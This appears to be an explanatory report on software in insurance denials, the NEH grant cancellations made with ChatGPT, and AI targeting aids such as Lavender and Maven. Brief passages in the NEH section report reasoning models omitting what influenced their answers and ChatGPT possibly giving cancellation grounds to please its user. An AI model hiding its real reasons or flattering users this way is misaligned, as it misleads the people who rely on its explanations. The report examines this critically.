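The plaintiffs allege that patients and doctors who ask for the nH Predict report are told that it is proprietary. The company denies this and says the report is meant to inform patients and families as well as staff. A patient who got the report would learn only that similar people tended to leave after 17 days. That does not justify ending this patient's care, and a notice that gave it as the reason would be easy to challenge.

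Patients appeal first to the insurer and then to an independent review organisation, which they can ask to reconsider. The next appeal goes to an administrative law judge and the last to the Medicare Appeals Council. The early stages can be quick. Glennette Kell, who had a metal frame immobilising her leg and could not walk, appealed a denial in September 2023 and won within two weeks. But the day before the decision, UnitedHealth sent her a second denial covering the following period, and a third notice arrived in early October. She appealed again, lost, and paid about $10,000 to stay. The plaintiffs say the company issues a new denial after each successful appeal to wear patients down. UnitedHealth disputes this.

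Repeated denials can have an innocent explanation, because a patient's condition changes and Medicare requires periodic reassessment. But Kell still had to file another appeal after winning one.

### The 90 percent error rate

News reports and social media posts often state that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. The phrase comes from the opening of the complaint. The plaintiffs later explain that they mean the share of denials reversed through UnitedHealth's internal appeals or by administrative law judges. They plead the figure "upon information and belief", which lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove. UnitedHealth Group denies the figure and suggests that it describes the whole Medicare Advantage market.

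The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, and 18 of those would succeed if the success rate were 90 percent. Those 20 appeals are very weak evidence about the 9,980 denials that nobody contested.

People who appeal are not a random sample of those denied coverage. Those with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, which would mean that uncontested denials are correct more often than appealed ones. But the sickest patients may be the least able to fill in a form, and some of the worst errors would then never be appealed.

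The complaint takes its 0.2 percent figure from a study of 2021 appeals in the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare. A parallel *Class Action Complaint* (2023) by Joanne Barrows and Susan Hagood against Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, repeats the figure. Potter reports that in Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of denied requests for advance approval, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. These figures are for the right programme, but they cover every insurer and every kind of care, so they don't measure nH Predict either.

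| Out of 10,000 denials | Rates alleged in the complaint | Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 20 | 1,200 |
| Reversals | 18 | 960 |
| Denials nobody contested | 9,980 | 8,800 |
| Lowest possible share of wrong denials | 0.2% | 9.6% |
| Highest possible share of wrong denials | 99.98% | 97.6% |

The last two rows assume that every appeal was decided correctly. Even with the larger number of appeals, the true share of insurers' denials that were wrong could be almost anything above 10 percent, and 10 percent would already be bad.

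The plaintiffs won fewer of their appeals than a 90 percent success rate would suggest. Kell and Darlene Buckner, who was recovering from heart surgery, each won an appeal. But Kell and two other plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry, lost at least nine appeals between them. Most of the lost appeals went to the independent review organisations, whose decisions the alleged 90 percent leaves out. A patient may therefore have poor odds at the stage that is quick enough to help, and better odds before a judge months or years later.

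nH Predict forecasts days of care and does not issue denials, so even a proven reversal rate would not be its error rate. Independent physicians could estimate the error rate of the denials by re-examining a random sample, including denials nobody appealed. Reviewing 400 files would be a small job for UnitedHealth or its regulator, and if the true error rate were 30 percent, the estimate would usually be within about five percentage points of it.

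### The rulings of February 2025 and March 2026

The Medicare Act overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans, so Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (13 February 2025) dismissed most of the claims. The plaintiffs' claims had included unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, negligence and unfair competition, according to the law firm AGG's summary, *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract.

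These claims survived because UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The judge wrote that the court "need only review insurance documents" to find out whether the company kept this promise, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The court will not decide whether Lokken needed more therapy or whether insurers should use forecasts at all. An insurer that had not specified in its documents who decides might have avoided the lawsuit altogether.

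The promise is also open to interpretation. If physicians signed each denial, UnitedHealth can argue that it kept it. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the signatures were a formality, whereas in the Uber case the company had the burden of proof.

That makes access to the company's records crucial. UnitedHealth first asked to limit the exchange of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, and the court refused. On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on:

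- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions
- UnitedHealth's policies on nursing facility claims since 2017, two years before it began using the program
- the savings it expected in this area when it bought naviHealth
- the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors
- government investigations of how it used AI in these decisions
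- the work of its internal AI Review Board

The fourth item should show whether a 1 percent target existed and what happened to people who missed it.

UnitedHealth does not have to disclose nH Predict's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because the court was not persuaded that they bear on the contract claims. This is reasonable for the claims that remain, since a manager's instructions are better evidence of who made the decision than the code is, and a target for employees would not appear in the code. But the code and data would matter a great deal for checking whether the forecasts are accurate or come out too short for certain groups of patients. That may never come out in the lawsuit, unless the internal analyses of nH Predict that UnitedHealth must produce happen to cover it.

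The order did not decide whether the program makes coverage decisions, which the court called an argument for later in the case. The orders since then have been procedural. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence supporting a class action. *Minute Entry* (Elkins, 2026), the magistrate judge's record of a hearing on 1 September, moved that deadline to 14 October and let UnitedHealth add a new defence. When the company filed its revised answer three days after the hearing, the court had not certified a class, so the case formally covered only the named plaintiffs.

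*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members paid premiums for a human review of their claims and did not get it, so the plans were worth less than they cost. This is a clever way to measure the harm because it doesn't require proof that a particular patient needed another week of care. UnitedHealth wants to respond with a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiffs can use another measure of damages, but it may require much more evidence about each patient.

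### Cigna's PxDx and the one-second review

Cigna, another large insurer, is defending a lawsuit over its PxDx system. PxDx compares the diagnosis on a medical bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna covers that test or procedure, and makes no forecast. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, a company doctor can reject the claim. Potter reports that the plaintiffs allege doctors rejected such claims in batches, at about one per second.

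At that speed, a doctor would sign 3,600 denials an hour and could not open any patient's file. Even a doctor with full authority and excellent training would have neither the time nor the information to review the cases, so if the allegation is true, the software made the decisions.

Cigna has defended PxDx as a simple way to speed up payment for routine, mostly inexpensive services, and has pointed out that the review happens after the patient has been treated. The stakes are indeed lower, since a wrong rejection leaves the patient with a bill, while a wrong denial in a nursing facility can send home someone who cannot climb the stairs. Even so, one second is not enough time for a medical review.

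The allegation against Cigna is unusually easy to test because it includes a figure for the seconds spent on each claim. Nobody has published a similar figure for naviHealth's physicians, who may well spend much longer on each case. Courts have not ruled on the merits of the Cigna case either. Under a *Minute Order* (2026) from April, the two sides will still be exchanging arguments in February 2027 over whether it can proceed as a class action.

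### Medicare's rule on individual circumstances

Since January 2024, a rule from Medicare's administrators has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base each decision about medical necessity on the individual patient, including the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or another suitable health professional must review a denial before the insurer issues it.

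Guidance to insurers in February 2024 addressed almost exactly the use of software at issue in the Lokken case. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but the prediction alone cannot justify ending coverage. Someone must reassess the patient's condition before the insurer sends notice that coverage is ending.

This rule sets a sensible limit, but UnitedHealth's description of its own process fully satisfies it. An insurer can therefore comply on paper while review dates and staff targets still influence when care ends. To detect this, Medicare's auditors would have to do more than check that each denial carries a physician's name. They would have to compare the dates care ended with the forecasts and ask how managers evaluate coordinators.

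The rule also gives patients little help in court. They can cite it in an appeal about their own care, but Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because of the federal law behind the rule. Patients therefore depend heavily on the regulator to notice a pattern across thousands of cases.

### State laws that require a clinician to decide

Several states have passed their own laws. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. It also requires insurers' software to consider the patient's own history and circumstances rather than rely solely on group data. Texas bars companies that review claims from letting an automated system make such a denial "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical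 judgement.

The Arizona wording is the most useful against something like PxDx because it requires individual review, and nobody can review 3,600 claims individually in an hour. A law that only requires a doctor to decide might not stop a doctor from approving a batch of rejections. An insurer could argue that the Texas wording, though it looks stricter, doesn't cover a program that helps to schedule reviews, because the program plays no part in the denial itself.

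None of these laws would have helped Lokken much, because the Medicare Act keeps states from regulating how Medicare Advantage plans make coverage decisions. Federal law also largely shields health plans that employers fund themselves from state regulation. State laws mainly protect people with other private insurance, who are younger on average and need less nursing care.

### The dispute over WISeR

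Medicare's rules limit what private insurers may do with software, but Medicare has also started its own experiment. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely requires advance approval. According to Potter, there were about one such review per hundred members in 2023, compared with almost two per member in Medicare Advantage.

A Medicare pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is planned to run for six years. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. A provider who doesn't request approval in advance faces a review before Medicare pays.

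The main objection is that the companies are paid a share of the spending they prevent. If the share were 10 percent, refusing a $10,000 procedure would earn a company $1,000, and approving it would earn nothing. Doctors' groups and members of Congress from both parties have criticised the pilot, and opponents in the House introduced a bill in 2025 to stop it.

Medicare's administrators reply that a licensed clinician must make every refusal, that providers can resubmit a request as often as they like, and that payments also depend on quality. They have a reasonable case for choosing these services, because Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose enormously within a few years and unnecessary operations harm patients and waste money. WISeR is also more open than nH Predict was, because the government announced the services, states and payment method in advance.

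Still, the clinician who must make every refusal works for a company that profits from refusals. Medicare can audit these companies and penalise them for wrongly refusing care. This will deter them only if auditors also sample uncontested refusals, since patients and doctors who give up leave no appeal to examine.

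## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums and universities. The cancellation letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, but two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, had picked the grants, partly by asking ChatGPT about them. A court has found that McDonald did not make the decisions, whereas it is still disputed whether UnitedHealth's doctors make the decisions they sign.

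In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) reconstructs how grants were selected for cancellation from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The opinion decides two joined lawsuits, one by three scholarly associations and the other by the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees.

### What career staff had already assessed

Congress created the NEH in 1965. Expert panels, the agency's staff and a council of private citizens review applications before the chairperson decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades at the agency, could recall only "a couple" of cancelled grants, and those involved recipients who had broken the terms.

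In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the awards made since President Biden took office in January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. McDonald testified that the aim was to identify grants for possible termination. The staff ratings were therefore also a political screening, though done by people who knew the agency's work.

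DOGE's Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government or administered grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants". On 13 March, Wolfson sent Fox and Cavanaugh the staff's spreadsheet, which they used as a starting point.

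Fox used ChatGPT to go back over the grants rated "not applicable" and find more that he could cancel.

### The prompt and the spreadsheets

Fox gave ChatGPT the short project descriptions from the staff's spreadsheet, each with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt asked for a factual reply of under 120 characters that began with yes or no and then gave an explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications or looked at the projects' websites.

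The prompt's wording made a "yes" likely. "At all" meant that even a slight connection counted, and most work in the humanities concerns some group of people. The prompt did not define "DEI", which could refer to preferences in hiring or to any book about a minority. It also limited the response to 120 characters, or about 20 words, which left little room to express doubt, and it did not offer "unclear" as an answer.

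One grant supported a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. Asked whether the project related to DEI, ChatGPT answered yes. Its explanation summarised the project and added the tag "#DEI", but gave no connection between the two.

A few words could change ChatGPT's answer, as happened with two grants for discussion programmes about war and military service. ChatGPT answered yes for a programme on Chinese American veterans because the programme would recognise their contributions. The other programme brought together veterans, serving soldiers and residents of West Texas to discuss war literature, and ChatGPT answered no because "this initiative focuses on veterans."

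Fox copied the answers word for word into spreadsheets that also drew on the staff's ratings. One column recorded whether a grant was DEI, and another, headed "DEI Rationale", gave the reason. He sent the spreadsheets to McDonald, who testified that he did not know ChatGPT had written any of the text and did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job.

DOGE placed about 1,477 grants on its lists "to cancel" and spared about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. It had marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI. According to the American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the rest came from a second sweep of remaining Biden-era grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

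Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the "keep" list, so ChatGPT labelling a grant as DEI was enough to end it. But nearly all the grants without that label were cancelled too. There were roughly 460 of them, and even if they included all 40 surviving grants, only about 9 percent survived.

### The acting chairman's objections

On 1 April McDonald wrote to Fox that where the rationale showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". He added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation.

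The day before, Fox had told McDonald that "we're getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had applied no such pressure and called the message a tactic to speed things up.

McDonald could tell when a rationale made no sense, and his office had legal power over grants, but in practice he could not use it. Fox and Cavanaugh could decide, but they lacked the expertise and files to judge a humanities project. Despite plenty of human involvement, nobody was both able to assess a grant and free to save it. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one case in which he had disagreed with a DEI rationale and kept the grant.

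DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the agency. The version in the opinion does not mention DEI or ChatGPT. It told recipients that their grant no longer served the agency's priorities and "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had not checked whether any of them had complied. A scholar who wanted to object would have started by proving compliance, which had nothing to do with the decision.

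### The ruling of 7 May 2026

The judge, Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan, declared the terminations unlawful on three grounds.

- **Free speech.** The First Amendment lets the government choose its own message, but NEH grants pay for private expression. The government withdrew them because it associated the projects with DEI or with the Biden administration, and it may not penalise a viewpoint or a political association in this way.
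- **Equal protection.** The Fifth Amendment restricts the federal government's use of traits such as race, religion and sex to treat people differently. DOGE had used these traits, along with ethnicity, national origin and sexual orientation, as criteria for cancelling grants.
- **Lack of legal authority.** Congress gave the power over these grants to the NEH's chairperson and gave DOGE none. A presidential order could not fill that gap.

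None of this establishes a general rule against using AI. The judgment could have been the same if Fox had read every description himself and written "DEI" in the margin. Better software would not have fixed the problem, because a model that correctly identified every project about a minority would have applied the unlawful criterion more thoroughly.

The government had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint, which reminded McMahon of a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." The opinion held that the classifications were the government's own for constitutional purposes, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers.

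McMahon did not decide the plaintiffs' claim that the terminations were "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for federal decisions made without proper reasoning. This was the claim that bore most directly on sloppy use of a chatbot. She left it open because recent Supreme Court orders made it uncertain whether her court could hear it and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. An agency that used the same prompt with proper authority and for a lawful purpose would therefore find little in the judgment about whether the answers were good enough to act on.

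### The government's position and the appeal

The government says it lawfully carried out the president's orders and cut discretionary spending. It denies selecting grants by protected characteristics, and says a new administration may pursue merit, reduce waste and decline to subsidise work outside its priorities. McDonald also testified that he was "the final decider", but the judge did not believe this, given McDonald's own email.

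The greatest risk to the plaintiffs is the government's argument that they sued in the wrong court. A grant resembles a contract, and contract claims against the government for more than $10,000 generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which has no general power to overturn unlawful decisions. The Supreme Court partly supported this view in two emergency orders in other grant disputes in 2025. McMahon found this case different because the plaintiffs rely on the Constitution and are not asking for payment. If the appeal judges disagree, they could throw out much or all of the judgment without addressing the use of ChatGPT.

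The equal protection ground may also be open to challenge, because DOGE sorted projects by subject, and the recipient of a grant on Black history need not be Black. But the free speech and authority grounds do not depend on this point.

The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history. *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page on the case by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, describes the appeal as under consideration by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. McMahon's order requires the government to rescind the termination notices and forbids it to cancel the grants again on similar grounds. It does not require immediate payment, so a scholar who took a year's unpaid leave for a project could still be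 waiting for the money after winning in court.

### Why ChatGPT's reason is not a record of the decision

A sentence in a column headed "DEI Rationale" is weak evidence of why ChatGPT answered as it did, and weaker evidence of why the government cancelled the grant, even though it looks like a note an official wrote while deciding.

A language model produces text in small pieces, each depending on the text before it. Fox's prompt asked for the verdict first, so the model's explanation had to suit whichever answer it had already given, "Yes." or "No." The explanation can be sensible, but the model wrote it after the answer it was supposed to support.

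Even models that write out their reasoning before answering often omit what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) gave two such models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of cases on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Newer models have since overtaken both, and the hints were artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's ChatGPT. But the experiment shows that a fluent explanation can omit what changed the answer.

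McMahon had a similar suspicion, writing that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them to please the user. The guess is plausible, but the opinion describes no test of it, and the answer about the West Texas programme shows that ChatGPT did not always supply such grounds.

Fox could easily have tested what influenced the answers by deleting "Chinese American" from the description of the veterans' programme, asking again several times and counting how often the answer changed. Repetition matters because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, whereas Robodebt's averaging formula always gave the same result from the same data. Checking the answers later would require the exact version of the model, its settings and the full conversation.

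Such a test would still explain only the model. The decision to cancel also depended on the rule that a yes meant termination, the president's orders and Fox's own views. The court learned about these from emails and Fox's sworn testimony. One of the cancelled grants was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob in Louisiana killed Black citizens in 1873. ChatGPT had written that the event significantly affected Black civil rights. When asked why that made the film DEI, Fox replied, "It's focused on a singular race." His answer is much better evidence of the government's reason than ChatGPT's sentence, because he was the one who put grants on the list.

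An agency can use a language model to draft an explanation, but an official must then check that it matches the actual grounds for the decision. EU law sets this standard by requiring an account of the procedure a company "actually applied".

### How the process became public

The use of ChatGPT became known because the grantees sued. They could not have learned about it from their letters, and McDonald could not have told them.

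The government first gave the court 27 documents, which it presented as the complete record. The documents did not show who had selected the grants, by what criteria, or that anyone had used AI. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to produce more and allowed the plaintiffs to question the officials involved. About 3,700 further documents followed in January. The government withheld 96 of them as privileged, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the judge ordered it to hand those over. In March she let the scholarly groups repost videos of the DOGE employees' testimony, according to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, so the public could watch Fox and Cavanaugh explain their method.

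These documents changed the outcome of the claim that DOGE lacked authority. In July 2025, before she had seen them, McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations on free speech grounds but thought the plaintiffs had not shown that they were likely to win on this claim. After seeing McDonald's email and the testimony, she ruled for them on it as well.

Some evidence is permanently lost because the officials used Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete automatically. McMahon criticised the government's failure to preserve records but refused to impose sanctions, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone had deleted them to obstruct the case.

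Large associations with experienced lawyers obtained the documents about eight months after filing their first lawsuit. A scholar who had lost a summer stipend would have had little chance of obtaining them alone.

### The federal rules on high-impact AI

The main US rules on how federal agencies may use AI are in a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The office issued it on 3 April 2025, the day the last termination notices went out, and gave agencies a year to put its safeguards in place. It therefore did not govern the NEH decisions, but it is a reasonable basis for judging whether a similar episode could happen now.

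The memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on matters such as civil rights or access to government programmes. Agencies must then follow a set of minimum practices, several of which address what went wrong at the NEH:

| Required for high-impact AI | What happened with the NEH grants |
|---|---|
| Testing before use, and a written impact assessment | The court's account mentions neither |
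| Training for the people who use the system | Fox did not know what ChatGPT understood by "DEI" |
| Human oversight and accountability | DOGE overruled the acting chairman |
| Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | The letter invited "only urgent questions" |

A lawyer in the case asked Fox whether he had done anything to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race, and he said no. Impact assessments have to consider effects on civil rights, so doing one honestly would have raised that question before the letters went out.

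But agencies decide for themselves whether a use is high-impact. An agency could skip the safeguards by arguing that a chatbot's answers were an intermediary step and not a principal basis for the decision. Its chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements in writing. The rules also depend on somebody reporting the use, which is less likely when an employee opens a public chatbot than when an agency buys a system. At the NEH, even the head of the agency did not know that ChatGPT had been used.

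The 2025 memorandum's minimum practices also no longer require agencies to notify people when AI has contributed to an unfavourable decision about them, as its 2024 predecessor did with some exceptions. Agencies must still publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which could reveal that an agency screens grants with a chatbot. But a historian could not learn from an inventory, or from an algorithm register, how the chatbot had classified her project.

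## AI in choosing military targets

When an army uses software to help choose whom and what to attack, a mistake usually kills people, which no court can reverse as it could the cancellation of a grant. The people on the target list have no chance to appeal. The remaining safeguards are the law of war, the army's checks before it fires, and investigations afterwards.

### Systems that propose targets and weapons that attack them

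A targeting aid proposes targets, and a person decides whether to attack them. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to a United Nations definition cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Some missile defences on warships can already do this, because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to approve each shot.

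Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, compare two uses of software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If the software only advises, a guard can watch the video, see that the person has no weapon and do nothing. If the software controls a weapon, the error can lead directly to an attack, possibly out of range of anyone who could call it off.

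The guard's job is easy, though, because the video shows the one fact the guard needs. A guard who saw only a name and a score, or had to review hundreds of videos in a shift, would lack the information or the time for meaningful review. Even a well-informed guard could accept a wrong flag because of automation bias. A targeting aid can therefore leave its users with little agency even though it never fires a weapon.

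### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, described a targeting aid that the Israeli army used in Gaza. The investigation relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their accounts.

According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the armed groups Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of those characteristics they shared, and people with high scores became potential targets for assassination. At one point, Lavender listed as many as 37,000 people. The training data also included some civil defence workers, who are rescuers. This is a serious flaw, because software trained on rescuers as examples of militants will give higher scores to other people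 who behave like rescuers.

The officers put Lavender's error rate at 10 percent, based on a manual check of several hundred of the people it had marked. On a list of 37,000, that would be 3,700 people with at most a loose connection to an armed group.

The average error rate can also hide a higher rate among people with lower scores. Suppose 5 percent of the 10,000 highest-scoring people are wrongly marked as militants, and 12 percent of the next 27,000. The rate for the whole list is still about 10 percent, but 3,240 of the 3,740 mistakes are in the second group. An army that lowers the threshold to get more targets will probably raise the error rate.

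According to Longreads (2024), which summarised the investigation, one officer said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Officers did not have to find out why Lavender had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. Checking the target's sex might catch a woman using a militant's old phone, but it could not distinguish a fighter from a male teacher.

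Twenty seconds per name is longer than the one second the insurer Cigna allegedly spent on each claim, but a decision to kill someone is far more serious. At twenty seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, roughly five working weeks. Spending an hour on each name would take 230 officers about a month, which is a lot of work but not obviously too much for an army planning to kill the people on the list.

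The army denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. In a statement to The Guardian, which also published the officers' accounts, it described a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said this was not a list of people it could attack. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and the army's additional restrictions. Nover observes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists.

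The army's statement that its rules require an examination does not refute the officers' accounts of what they did, because officers under pressure can skip it. Six similar accounts are decent evidence that cursory review happened early in the war, but weaker evidence of how common it was or how long it lasted. Records of how long analysts spent on each person and how many people they rejected could settle the question, but the army controls those records.

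### Maven and the pace of the war on Iran

The United States has been much more open about using AI to choose targets in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources and recommends targets.

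The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day, which is one every three minutes. Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. Five people familiar with the matter said that both militaries were using Maven. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The pace alone does not show that the reviews were poor, because many people work in parallel and a military can study fixed sites for months before a war. But *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Maven reduced work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. The important question is whether anyone used the time saved to check the targets.

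Public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, and less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84 percent. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the system used in Iran. They also don't measure the kind of failure that occurred in Minab, where the military hit the building it meant to hit but did not know, or ignored, that it was a school.

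### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and reported that two cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, EconoTimes reports. Other death tolls reach about 180, the figure in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

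The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. But Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that, years before the attack, satellite images showed walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the military area, as well as a playground and sports markings. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

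The Pentagon has not published its own explanation. In March, an unnamed US official said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). In May, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said the full investigation was "coming to an end". In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to hold back the report until after the midterm elections in early November. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

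### What officials said about the cause

Because the report is secret, the public knows about the cause largely from officials who described the inquiry to journalists. They said an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military database. That database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Maven then included the site among those it recommended attacking on the first day.

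The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, and that some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. According to the article, the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, but the Minab compound was a fixed site it had already identified. Such errors also predate Maven. TRT World notes that flawed intelligence led US forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three Chinese citizens. The head of the CIA later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its workforce was "spread thin".

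The two explanations are compatible. People let the record go out of date, which can happen without AI. But if some staff believed that Maven checked the records, they had less reason to check them themselves. Officials at Australia's employment department made a similar mistake with the Targeted Compliance Framework. A few anonymous accounts cannot show how much this belief about Maven mattered in Minab, and they may be selective, since officials have an interest in blaming either the software or another office.

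The retired US general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. But this does little to answer the criticism, because even an experienced official with full authority may be unable to make a good decision about attacking a "Revolutionary Guard facility" if that label is false.

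### What Palantir and Anthropic said

A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the American coverage. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Palantir also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

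Palantir has a point, because a software company can't be expected to know what every building in Iran is for. But a program that recommends targets from old records passes on their mistakes, and it could at least show when someone last verified each record. If Central Command staff thought Maven checked the records, someone failed to explain to them what it couldn't do, and they were using a system they didn't understand because of a failure of transparency inside the military.

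The Decoder reports that Maven contained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

This is believable, since a developer may be unable to see what happens when its model runs inside another company's product in a secret military system. It also shows that a developer's usage rules can achieve little when only the customer knows whether it has followed them. Responsibility for the school is now spread so widely among the analyst, the database managers, Central Command, Palantir and Anthropic that Saeri and colleagues' term "accountability sink" fits well.

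### The case for faster targeting aids

A good targeting aid could save civilians. Armies collect far more information than their analysts can read. In Minab the crucial note already existed, and software that searched every database and compared old records with recent images might have found it. Speed can also save lives, as when an army has a few minutes to find a mobile launcher before the launcher fires at a city. People working slowly also make terrible mistakes, as in Belgrade. On this view, rejecting such tools will make an army slower without making it more humane.

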